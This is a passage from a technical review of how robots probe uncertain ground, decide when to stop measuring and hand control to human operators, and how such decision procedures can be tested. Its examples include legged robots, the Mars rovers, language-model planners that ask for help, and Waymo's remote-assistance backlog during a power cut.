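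Medeiros and colleagues tested their quadruped on a 1 m platform of wooden planks that tilted on springs when the robot stepped away from the central supports. The platform looked flat on the elevation map. With ground testing, the robot crossed it both with and without the map. With the same controller but no ground testing, its legs got trapped under the planks. In one case, the robot pressed around the first point and found that its foot was too close to the edge of a plank.

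The robot also crossed a bed of loose rocks without a map. The researchers conclude that the reduced force was enough to detect collapses and prevent falls. But tilting planks and loose rocks can move under a fairly light load, so a brittle crust that breaks only at nearly the full load would be a harder test. The paper reports five complete crossings of the planks but not the number of failed attempts, and it gives no count for the rocks.

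### The time that testing takes

Crossing the planks took 6.5 minutes on average, at about 15 cm per minute. The planner allows four seconds for a stride that moves the body 10 cm, so a metre would take roughly 40 seconds without testing. Tennakoon and colleagues give no walking speed for the hexapod. They note that testing with every leg would make the robot more cautious but much slower.

Pressing faster makes the results less reliable. *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (Fulcher, Caporale and colleagues, 2025) compares a slow crawl with a trot over loose sand with a plaster crust. In the crawl, three legs hold the body still while the fourth presses, and a full stride takes 20 seconds. In the trot, the robot takes about two strides per second. The software reports a break in the crust whenever the force on a foot suddenly drops by more than 5 N.

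| Gait | Breaks detected | False alarms on steps without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Slow crawl | 7 of 11 | 3 of 73 |
| Trot | All | 56 of 64 |

During the trot, the software detected every break, but only because it reported one on nearly every step. Its reports during the crawl were much more trustworthy, but it still missed more than a third of the breaks. In the crawl, the foot also stops pressing at about 30 N to keep the robot stable, although each foot bears about 39 N on average when three of them carry the 12 kg robot. A crust could therefore hold during the test and break once the robot stands on it. The crawl was designed mainly to measure soil, and a robot that used it to decide where to step would need to press harder.

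A robot can save more time by testing fewer places. *Traversability analysis with vision and terrain probing for safe legged robot navigation* (Haddeler, Chuah and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that uses a camera to find plants and water, which may hide a pit or soft soil. The robot stops and presses on these places with a small arm, much as the rescue robot touches the bottom of a puddle. Because it uses an arm instead of a leg, it doesn't have to balance on three feet. The test result overrides the camera's estimate.

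This works only if dangerous ground looks suspicious. The robot would have no reason to test the tilting planks, and the rover Spirit's camera images gave no warning at Troy. Wilson and colleagues suggest walking slowly and measuring carefully near boundaries, and moving faster across uniform ground. That could help the robot detect changes it can see or feel in advance, but it could still miss an isolated weak spot in uniform ground.

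### Opportunity's trial entry into Victoria crater

A wheeled rover has no spare leg to press on the ground with, so it usually has to test the ground by driving onto it. In September 2007, NASA wanted to send Opportunity, Spirit's twin, into the 800 m wide Victoria crater on Mars. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that this could be Opportunity's last trip if the terrain proved more difficult than expected, but that the rover's managers had decided the rewards outweighed the risks. They still wanted to make sure it could get back out.

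On 11 September, the team commanded Opportunity to drive just far enough to get all six wheels onto the inner slope, then back out to assess how much the wheels had slipped. *Opportunity's First Dip into Victoria Crater* (2007), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), states that the rover was to stop if its wheels slipped by more than 40%, the level at which it covers only 60 cm for every metre its wheels turn. JPL's *Rover Status Report* (2007) for that day states that the rover drove in about 4 m and backed uphill about 3 m. On the last step, the slip exceeded the limit, and the rover stopped with its front wheels still inside the crater.

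Two days later, the rover finished backing out over a sand ripple at the rim. According to JPL's next *Rover Status Report* (2007), the team took this as confirmation of a safe way out. The rover immediately drove back in and ended the day about 6 m inside the rim.

The trial followed the main design rules from the legged robots. A robot should test close to ground already judged safe, and Opportunity stayed within a few metres of the rim. The test should use the load and movement of the real action. Opportunity put its full weight on the slope and climbed it in reverse, which was the part the team was unsure about. The time spent testing should be in proportion to the possible loss, and the trial took two days, which was short compared with the several weeks planned for the investigation. The slip limit reduced the chance that spinning wheels would dig the rover in.

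The trial was still riskier than pressing with one foot, because it put all six wheels on the slope before the team had confirmed the way back. If the first 4 m had hidden soft soil like that at Troy, the trial could have trapped the rover. A successful exit also confirmed the route only as far as the rover had driven. By the end of 13 September, Opportunity was about 2 m deeper than in the trial, on a part of the slope it had not yet tried to climb.

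## When to stop measuring and hand control to a person

If the rescue robot touches every hidden cell under the puddle and still finds no flipper posture that passes its safety threshold, it hands control of the flippers to the operator. It can also do this earlier, but whether it should depends on what another measurement might still achieve and whether the operator is likely to do better.

### When nothing is left to measure

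Pecka and colleagues' rule is easy to program because it doesn't require estimating what the next touch will find. It also leaves the operator with a complete map.

The rule can also be slow. With the touch and travel times assumed earlier for the arm, touching 50 neighbouring cells takes just over four minutes. The robot keeps touching cells even if the first few touches find a deep hole in its path. The rule also needs an exception for cells the arm can't reach, because otherwise the robot would never finish measuring and so never call a person.

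### When no measurement is worth its cost

A robot that weighs the value of each measurement can stop measuring sooner. In the hidden-hole example, each reading deducts 1 point from the robot's score and a handover deducts 5. After two alarms in a row, the probability that the ground is safe is about 1%. Even a perfect measurement would then raise the expected score by only 0.18 points, less than the 1 point deducted for taking it, so the robot should call the operator at once.

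Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply the same reasoning to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, read another of its sensors, or ask a person. The right repair costs 1 unit. A wrong diagnosis costs 11 in all, because the robot has to undo the wrong repair and start again. A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected costs are

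$$\text{act: } 11 - 10p, \qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5p.$$

The robot should therefore ask when $p$ is below about 0.59. If the penalty for asking were 1 unit, it should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.82. At a penalty of 6 the threshold falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

Reading another sensor costs 0.5 units, but its value depends on how well the robot can interpret the data. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models Pathak and Krishna tested, identified the cause of a failed grasp 31% of the time from camera images alone and 51% of the time when it also received a text summary of the forces on the wrist and gripper. By the formulas, acting on the images alone costs 7.9 units, reading the force data first costs 6.4, and asking a person costs 5.5, so the robot should ask. If a question cost 6 units, the total for asking would be 8.5, and the robot should read the force data first.

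A small classifier trained on the force data identified the correct cause 98.6% of the time. A robot with that accuracy would incur a loss of about 1.6 units and would have no reason to ask a person, even if each question added a loss of only 1 unit. In such a case, interpreting the robot's sensor data better would reduce the loss more than improving the rule for when to ask.

None of the six models followed the cost formula. Three asked in every episode, whether a question cost 1 or 10. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes, which was too rarely when the cost was low. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs. They tested fairly small open models on 35 or 36 episodes for each type of failure, and leave larger models to future work.

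### When time or a budget runs out

Some situations have a deadline, and the robot has to leave the person enough of the remaining time. If $D$ is the time left, it can go on measuring for at most

$$D - T_{\text{takeover}} - T_{\text{task}},$$

where $T_{\text{takeover}}$ is how long the operator may need to take control and $T_{\text{task}}$ is how long the operator then needs to finish. Suppose rising water will reach the rescue robot in three minutes, and the operator needs up to 30 seconds to take over and 90 seconds to drive clear. The robot has one minute for measuring, enough for 12 neighbouring cells. If it uses all three minutes, the operator takes over a robot that is already under water. The lunar repair robot makes a similar calculation when it works out the last moment at which it can request approval from Earth.

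A fixed budget of touches is simpler, but it doesn't adapt to what the touches find. With a budget of 12, the robot may stop one touch before finding a safe posture, or make ten more touches after the first two have given it enough information to decide. A deadline or a budget therefore works best as an upper limit, combined with a cost rule that can end the measuring earlier.

### When more than one action is still plausible

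*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot whose planner is a language model should ask a person for help. The model writes up to four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds another option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. Conformal prediction uses these scores to select the plausible options, based on the model's scores for the correct option in 400 earlier examples. If only one option is plausible, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose among the plausible options.

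For instance, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model scores the plastic bowl at 0.6 and the metal one at 0.3. If the calibration examples give a cut-off of 0.2, both bowls stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. With a cut-off of 0.4, only the plastic bowl would stay in the set, and the robot would take it without asking.

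The designer chooses a target success rate, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right option at least that often. For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score the correct option receives at any step. The guarantee then covers the entire task, even though each step depends on earlier ones.

A real arm using this method had to sort three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it knew. In 50 trials, it completed 74% of the tasks, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. With three items to sort, asking at more than half of the steps makes at least one question per trial nearly certain. A simpler method that added up the model's confidence scores asked in every trial.

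In another experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of 85%. It chose a correct plan in 87% of the trials but completed the task in only about three quarters of them, because the arm can fail to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute whatever it chooses and that the person always answers correctly. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that exchangeability is less plausible when decisions come in sequence.

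The rule suits questions about what a person wants. No sensor could have shown the sorting robot that its user disliked doughnuts. At the puddle, however, the operator has no preference between two safe postures, so a robot that called the operator whenever two postures were plausible would interrupt needlessly. The rule also doesn't account for whether the robot could resolve the question itself with an easy measurement.

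In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to compare descriptions of these outcomes with the instruction. This gives a set of plausible choices, which can include "none of the above". If the set contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to steer the arm, then learns from the correction.

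When a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of the time steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. On a harder task, fitting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order.

These figures count a question as a single time step, however long the person takes to answer, which favours the new method. But they also leave out the effort of watching the robot constantly, which favours the method where a person steps in at will. The rule also makes the robot ask the user to clarify the instruction if the set contains one movement and "none of the above", even though the doubt may be about whether the arm can do the job.

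### Whether the person does better

A handover helps only if the operator makes better decisions than the robot would. Pecka and colleagues compared manual with automatic control of a robot's flippers in more than 115 minutes of driving over 775 m of stairs, rubble, pallets and forest floor. The three operators, one of them experienced, saw only a 3D map and the robot's position and tilt. The table gives some of the median times.

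| Obstacle | Operator | Manual flippers | Automatic flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Experienced | 154.0 s | 150.6 s |
| Stairs | First inexperienced | 267.3 s | 157.9 s |
| Stairs | Second inexperienced | 273.7 s | 178.8 s |
| Rubble 1 | First inexperienced | 164.0 s | 66.9 s |
| Rubble 2 | Second inexperienced | 114.0 s | 63.2 s |
| Forest 1 | Experienced | 65.7 s | 74.4 s |

On the stairs, automatic control saved the inexperienced operators 35% to 41% of their time. It made almost no difference there to the experienced operator, who was faster by hand on one of the forest obstacles. Part of the time saved came from avoiding a delay in the manual controls, which made the robot stop for about a second whenever the operator changed the flippers. But the inexperienced operators typically made only 9 to 12 changes on the stairs, so these stops explain only about a tenth of the time they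 saved there.

Automatic control did not clearly make motion on the stairs gentler. With automatic control, the median number of penalty points for steep tilts and rough motion fell from 28 to 23 for the experienced operator, stayed at 16 for one inexperienced operator, and rose from 21 to 24 for the other.

In a separate baseline, operators could look directly at the robot, and their times were shorter still. This suggests a person is most useful when they have information the robot lacks.

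These trials did not test handover after failed sensing. The arm stayed folded throughout, and the operators drove the robot from the start of each obstacle, so nobody had to take over a robot that had stopped halfway. The controller would call for help only where it had found no safe posture, and those places may also be the hardest for a person. An inexperienced operator who is slower on ordinary stairs may still recognise a danger that the controller has misjudged, but we can't tell from these trials how often that would happen.

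### What a handover needs

The robot first needs a safe state to wait in. On flat ground in front of a puddle, the rescue robot can stand still. A drone uses energy to hover, and a car that stops in a junction blocks other traffic. A robot that may need help should therefore ask before it enters a place where it can't safely wait.

The person also needs enough time. The best measurements come from research on drivers who take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the interval between a warning or a hazard and the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies' mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

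The longest response time came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, so a slow response doesn't prove that a driver couldn't have reacted faster. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. Warnings with sound or vibration cut response times by about 1.4 seconds compared with purely visual ones, although few studies tested this.

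A robot's designer should not plan around average takeover times. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than these averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

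Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the drivers were already sitting behind the wheel. A remote operator would probably take longer to take control of the rescue robot, because they may first have to open its video feed and work out where the robot is.

To save that time, the robot should pass on the evidence it has gathered. At the puddle, this would include which heights came from the laser and which from the arm, which cells are still empty, and why each posture failed. A bare request for help would leave the operator to start again, and the robot's own conclusion could mislead them. Pathak and Krishna examined the questions generated by two of their models and found no open questions about what had gone wrong. Most were requests for the person to confirm a particular cause, even right after the model had generated the answer that nobody could determine the cause from the images.

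The robot also has to understand the reply. In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cause 79% of the time when the scripted person used the wording of the robot's own list, but only 54% of the time when the person said something like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". The change in wording hardly affected two of the four models tested, so a designer would need to check its effect on each model.

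### Driverless cars in a power cut

A handover also needs an available operator, which is hardest to arrange when many robots share a few operators. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has remote staff who respond to queries from its cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a person. On the day of the San Francisco power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests spiked suddenly, the staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of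 the street with their hazard lights flashing.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) quotes a text message from the city's mayor telling Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service that evening, told its cars to pull over, and resumed the next day.

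Waymo told city officials that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 vehicles, or at least 35 for each person on duty. That ratio can work well as long as the cars need help at different times.

Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 160 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a person. A power cut causes such a surge because many cars need help at once, much as a single plank over a hole can spoil every reading the arm takes.

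CBS News reported that the mobile network also failed, so that cars lost contact with Waymo, but Waymo's own account mentions only the backlog. Extra staff would not help a car that can't reach them, so such a car needs to be able to pull over by itself.

Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. When this happens, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

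Waymo responded mainly by making its cars request fewer confirmation checks. It said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", a change that Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews.

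Giving the cars this information supplies a missing measurement, because knowing about the power cut helps explain why a signal is dark. The safety of asking staff less often depends on how often their answers had changed what a car did, and Waymo's statement gives no figure for this. The checks added little safety if staff nearly always confirmed the car's own choice, but if they corrected even one choice in a hundred, dropping the checks at 7,000 junctions could have led to 70 bad decisions.

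ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and its cars were still encountering situations they had no set response for.

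Soon after the power cut, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules to make sure remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted companies to prove their cars could cope with an earthquake. In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies.

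Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. Requiring a car to stay in contact with a person is useful only if the car can also stop safely when contact fails.

### Asking too often and asking too late

Pathak and Krishna's formulas show that asking too often can be as harmful as asking too rarely. For a robot whose own diagnosis is right 31% of the time, failing to ask adds about 4.3 units of avoidable penalty when a question carries a penalty of 1 unit, and asking adds about 4.7 units when a question carries a penalty of 10. Needless questions can also harm the next robot in the queue, and an operator who spends all day confirming obvious answers may start to approve requests without looking at them.

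If a robot asks for help too late, or in the wrong place, the operator may no longer be able to prevent an accident. A driverless car that learns a traffic light is out two streets ahead can ask while it can still park or choose another route. If it asks only after stopping in the junction, it may delay a fire engine behind it even if the operator answers correctly. Before an action the robot can't undo, it is therefore better to ask early, even if many of the questions prove unnecessary.

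Operators can handle early questions only if most robots resolve most of their uncertainties themselves, which measurements that take little time or energy help them do. A robot should also check how long the queue for an operator is before it relies on getting an answer. When the operators are busy, it can take more readings, slow down, or stay out of places where waiting would be unsafe.

A robot should not take more risk because help is slow to arrive. In the hidden-hole example, if a long queue raised the penalty for a handover above 12 points, a robot with no sensor would cross, and it would fall into the hole one time in five. In a power cut, every robot in the fleet would face the same queue and start to accept more risk at the same moment. A fixed safety threshold prevents this, but it leaves some robots waiting.

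## Testing the procedure and finding its failures

To judge whether a robot is ready to decide for itself what to measure and when to act, testers need results for whole decisions, for example from the moment the robot stops in front of a puddle to the moment it acts or hands over control. Testing each step separately isn't enough, because a single error, such as a wrong map or stopping measurement too early, can make the decision unsafe even when the other steps work well.

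### Five measures

| Measure | How to count it | How a poor system can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Actions that cause harm or break a safety condition, per action taken | It attempts only the easiest cases |
| Unnecessary measurements | Measurements beyond the fewest that would have led to the same decision | It stops too early |
| Unnecessary handovers | Handovers where the robot could have found a safe action | It acts when it should hand over |
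| Time to decision | Time until the robot acts or a person takes over | It skips measurements |
| Calibration at stopping | Estimated probability of safety when the robot stops measuring, against the share of safe outcomes | It gives every case the same average estimate |

A robot's failure rate depends on whether the tester divides its falls by the puddles it encounters or by the puddles it crosses. Suppose a bold robot and a timid robot each encounter 100 puddles. The bold robot crosses 90 and falls twice, so it fails at 2% of puddles and in 2.2% of crossings. The timid robot crosses 20 and falls once, so it fails at 1% of puddles but in 5% of crossings. The timid robot falls less often per puddle, but it is worse at recognising which puddles are safe.

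To count unnecessary measurements and handovers, testers have to know what the robot would have found if it had continued measuring. In a simulation, the software can reveal the whole map, but at a real puddle the testers have to finish measuring after the robot has decided. The fewest touches that would have been enough in hindsight is a strict standard, because no robot knows the results beforehand. It works better for comparing two policies on the same puddles than as a target.

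The success rate that Pecka and colleagues reported can't replace these measures. It doesn't depend on the safety threshold, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have acted, touched another cell or called the operator.

The time to decision should include computing time and any wait for an operator, and the tester should look at the slowest cases as well as the median. The mission times that Huang and colleagues report, for example, exclude the language model's computing time.

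### Gaps that are themselves a warning

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing values, which Rezvan and colleagues define by what the gaps depend on. Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps don't depend on any values, recorded or missing, as when a loose cable occasionally drops laser readings. They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on values the robot has, as when a box of known height hides the floor behind it. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when water collects in low ground and the laser gets no readings from the cells that are most likely to be deep.

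At a puddle, the gap itself is therefore evidence of danger. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{hole}\mid\text{gap})}{P(\text{flat}\mid\text{gap})} = \frac{P(\text{hole})}{P(\text{flat})} \times \frac{P(\text{gap}\mid\text{hole})}{P(\text{gap}\mid\text{flat})}.$$

Suppose that 5% of cells are holes and the rest are flat, and that water covers 80% of the holes but only 10% of the flat cells. A hole is then 8 times as likely as a flat cell to be under water, and a cell under water has about a 30% chance of being a hole.

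An engineer who tests the robot by hiding cells in complete maps, regardless of terrain, would miss this. Of those hidden cells, 5% are holes, so a robot that puts the probability of a hole at 5% would look calibrated in the test. At real puddles, holes would be six times as common as it predicts.

The arm can reveal the problem if the software records its prediction for each cell before the arm touches it. Suppose the software predicts that 5% of cells are holes, and the testers pick one cell at random in each of 20 puddles. The arm should find about one hole, and finding six would be a clear warning that the prediction is too low. The testers have to pick the cells because a measurement policy might concentrate on cells that are unusually deep or unusually easy to predict.

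Hiding cells is still useful for comparing ways to fill gaps, and hiding low cells more often than high ones can make the test more realistic. If nobody knows the right ratio, the engineer can try several and find the one at which the robot starts to make unsafe choices.

### Wrong values in a complete map

A robot that measures only missing values never checks whether its existing values are wrong. Číhala and colleagues' October 2026 paper on flipper control shows the map that a robot built while climbing a pallet. The map contains a tall spike behind the robot, where there was no object. A reflected laser beam had produced a false height, and the map stored it like any other height.

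Pecka and colleagues' robot would not touch such a spike with its arm, because the arm measures only empty cells. If the spike made every configuration look unsafe and no cells were empty, the robot would call the operator without taking any measurements. A tester would see this as an unnecessary handover. A false height that made a hole look like flat ground would be worse, because the robot would drive on and could fall before anyone noticed the error.

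Číhala and colleagues used a good test for this kind of failure. They ran each map-based controller once with the robot's own map and once with an accurate map, so the difference in scores showed how much the map's errors mattered. In simulation, every controller scored lower with the robot's own map, by between 0.008 and 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller that lost most never got stuck with the accurate map, but with the robot's own map it needed help to get free over 7.5% of the distance.

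On a real pallet, one controller's score dropped from 0.713 to 0.651, while another's rose from 0.662 to 0.695. Each score comes from a single ride of ten crossings, so chance may explain some of these changes. The researchers also restarted the mapping software before each obstacle, which gave errors little time to build up. They therefore regard the measured losses as a lower bound.

A tester can also insert false spikes and false floors into recorded maps and count how often the robot detects them. To detect a false height, the robot needs conflicting evidence, such as a cell that looks different from another angle or a flipper that touches the ground sooner than the map predicts. The robot should then treat the cell as empty so that the arm can measure it.

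### Overestimates at the moment of stopping

The stopping rule can turn small errors in the safety estimates into a consistent bias. The flipper controller checks five configurations and may stop measuring as soon as one passes. A configuration can pass because it is safe or because its safety is overestimated, and each extra configuration or check makes it more likely that one passes because of an overestimate.

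For example, suppose all five configurations have a true safety of 0.75 and the threshold is 0.8, so the robot should not use any of them. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each configuration then has a 16% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.841^5 \approx 0.58.$$

If two more touches each produced new, independent errors, the chance that some configuration would pass at least one of the three checks would be about 93%. Real errors carry over from one touch to the next, so the true chance would be lower, but each additional check could only raise it.

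The estimates in this example average 0.75, so a tester who looked at all of them together would find nothing wrong. But the robot acts only on the estimates that pass, and those average 0.83. Testers therefore have to check calibration at the moment the robot stops measuring. Pecka and colleagues' comparison of measurement policies can't show calibration at that moment, because they recorded success after each number of touches instead of at the touch where the robot would have stopped.

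If the estimates were calibrated given everything the robot had measured, they would stay calibrated even when the robot chose among them and stopped early. Of all the times the robot stopped at an estimate of 0.85, 85% would turn out to be safe.

Checking the estimates at the point where the robot stops measuring takes several hundred trials to detect a moderate bias reliably. With only 100, chance alone typically shifts the share of safe outcomes by about four percentage points. If fewer outcomes are safe than estimated, engineers can lower the estimates to match and confirm the correction on new drives. They have to repeat the check after changing the threshold, the measurement policy or the number of configurations, because each affects which estimates pass.

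### Stored records without the values a policy needs

Engineers often want to compare measurement policies on stored records before risking a robot. But a new policy may choose a cell that nobody measured at the time. Dropping that record may leave an unrepresentative sample, and making the policy choose another cell means testing a different policy.

Suppose the records cover 100 puddles with steep banks and 100 with gentle banks. Operators probed the depth of 80 steep ones and 20 gentle ones. A new policy would probe every puddle and then find a safe posture at 60% of the steep ones and 95% of the gentle ones, for an overall success rate of 77.5%. But in the 100 records that include a depth, it would succeed at 48 steep puddles and 19 gentle ones, a rate of 67%.

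The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each usable record by one over the probability that someone recorded the value. Each steep puddle counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each gentle one 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted successes are 60 for steep puddles and 95 for gentle ones, a total of 155 out of 200, which gives the correct 77.5%.

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a version of this method from von Kleist and colleagues (2025) and states the conditions the method needs. First, every set of measurements that the new policy might take must have some chance of appearing in the records. If nobody ever probed a gentle puddle, no weighting could make up for the missing data. Second, whether a value was recorded can depend only on things that the records always include. If operators probed wherever the water looked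 dark but nobody noted its colour, the weights would be wrong.

The same paper identifies another bias, which affects policies scored by how much uncertainty they remove. When a measurement is rare in the records, the model has had little chance to learn what its results mean. The total uncertainty about an outcome $Y$ after measurements $s$, given the stored data $D$, has two parts:

$$H(Y\mid s,D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(Y\mid s,\theta)\right]}_{\text{remains with unlimited data}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta\mid s,D)}_{\text{due to limited data}},$$

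where $\theta$ stands for the unknown relationship between measurements and outcome. Take a rarely used probe whose reading means either a 90% or a 10% chance of a hole, and suppose the records are too few to show which. The model's overall prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the probe looks useless. Under either relationship, though, only 0.47 bits would remain.

To correct this, the researchers generate many relationships that fit the data, calculate the entropy under each and average the results. They tested the correction on 1,000 datasets for each of three kinds of artificial problem with known answers. Scores based on total uncertainty undervalued the measurements most. The corrected scores were closer to the true values and ranked policies at least as well, with the largest gains where many values were missing.

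On hospital records for predicting sepsis, the correction again reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking of policies. The researchers think the corrections were too imprecise to change the order. An engineer who only needs to pick the better of two policies might gain nothing from the correction.

The correction estimates what a measurement would be worth to a robot that could already interpret it, which may not be what a safety tester wants to know. A robot trained on the same few records still couldn't tell whether the probe's reading meant 90% or 10%, and shouldn't act as though it could.

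Missing values in the training records can also lead to a worse policy, as Rezvan and colleagues show with a small example. A first measurement shows which of two others will give the correct answer, so a policy that takes the first and then the one it indicates is always correct. A single shortcut measurement costs as much as those two measurements together and is correct 75% of the time. If a share $p$ of the values is missing at random from the training records, the two-step route appears to be correct only $1 - p/2$ of the time. With 60% missing, that is 70%, so the trained policy takes the shortcut. More records with the same share of missing values don't help.

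Rezvan and colleagues then removed 70% of the values from the training records of eight datasets. On average, the score of Opportunistic Learning, which plans several measurements ahead, fell by 0.092, while the score of DIME, a greedy method, fell by only 0.002. Filling the gaps with plausible values from a generative model often recovered part of the loss, but sometimes did worse than leaving the gaps. They could measure the loss because they tested every policy on complete cases.

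A robotics team can avoid much of this by having the arm touch a few randomly chosen cells at every stop during trials, regardless of what the policy recommends. Every reachable cell then has a known chance of appearing in the data.

### What zero failures prove

A test without any failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

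$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 7,000 for the 21,000 simulated lunar trials without a hazardous action, and about 5% for the 58 runs with the language model. To show that a robot fails less than once in 100,000 decisions, a team would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

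Counting trials can overstate the evidence. Many runs never test the safety rule, because the planner doesn't propose anything dangerous. In the 58 runs, the executor withheld 23 proposals with unverified conditions, so the upper bound on the failure rate per such proposal is about 12%. Repeated runs of the same mission may also succeed or fail together. The study had sixteen missions, and if all runs of a mission behaved alike, the bound would be about 17%.

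The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. All 21,000 trials had correct observations. A theorem already rules out hazardous actions under that assumption, so the trials mainly checked that the program and its model matched the proof. When the researchers made 5% of the observations wrong, they saw two hazardous actions in 1,000 trials, a rate about 14 times the bound of 1 in 7,000. Similarly, a thousand safe crossings of dry pallets provide no bound on the rate of hazardous actions at puddles.

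If engineers change the software after a failure, they should restart the trial count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. The old failures can still serve as a fixed set of test cases that each new version has to pass.

### Whether the robot needed the measurement

Číhala and colleagues' map-free controller crossed the log hidden in tall grass, which raises the question of whether a robot needs to know the terrain at all. Twenty times a second, the controller reads the robot's tilt and moves the flippers to level the body. It treats the robot as stuck when it should be moving but its position has varied by less than 2 mm over the last half second. The controller then pushes all four flippers down to lift the body. If that hasn't worked after eight seconds, it raises them for 2.5 seconds and tries again. The controller doesn't need terrain heights, but the robot still uses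 its laser to detect whether it is moving.

In simulation, the researchers compared the map-free controller with twelve map-based controllers on a course of twelve obstacles. When each used the robot's own sensors, the map-free controller scored highest, at 0.817, against 0.810 for the best map-based controller. An expert who drove by hand while watching the robot scored 0.888. On the real pallet, the map-free controller came second, with 0.703 against 0.721. It scored 0.680 in a separate ride with more accurate position data, so a gap of 0.018 between two controllers is weak evidence that one is better.

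The controller's weakness on the pallet was ground clearance, because it can't detect obstacles ahead and raises the body only once one is underneath. That is acceptable if the first contact does no harm, as with a pallet or a log. At the edge of a deep hole, the robot might already be falling by the time the controller detected the tilt. The scores don't measure such accidents. They combine shock, tilt and clearance, and the researchers freed the robot whenever it got stuck, so every run reached the end.

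Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, asked how often trained robots need new observations. They used seven simulated tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup and threading a needle. Their robots planned several actions at a time, so the researchers could withhold observations for $h$ steps while a robot carried out its plan. They defined the value of sensing in state $s$ as the reward lost by doing so:

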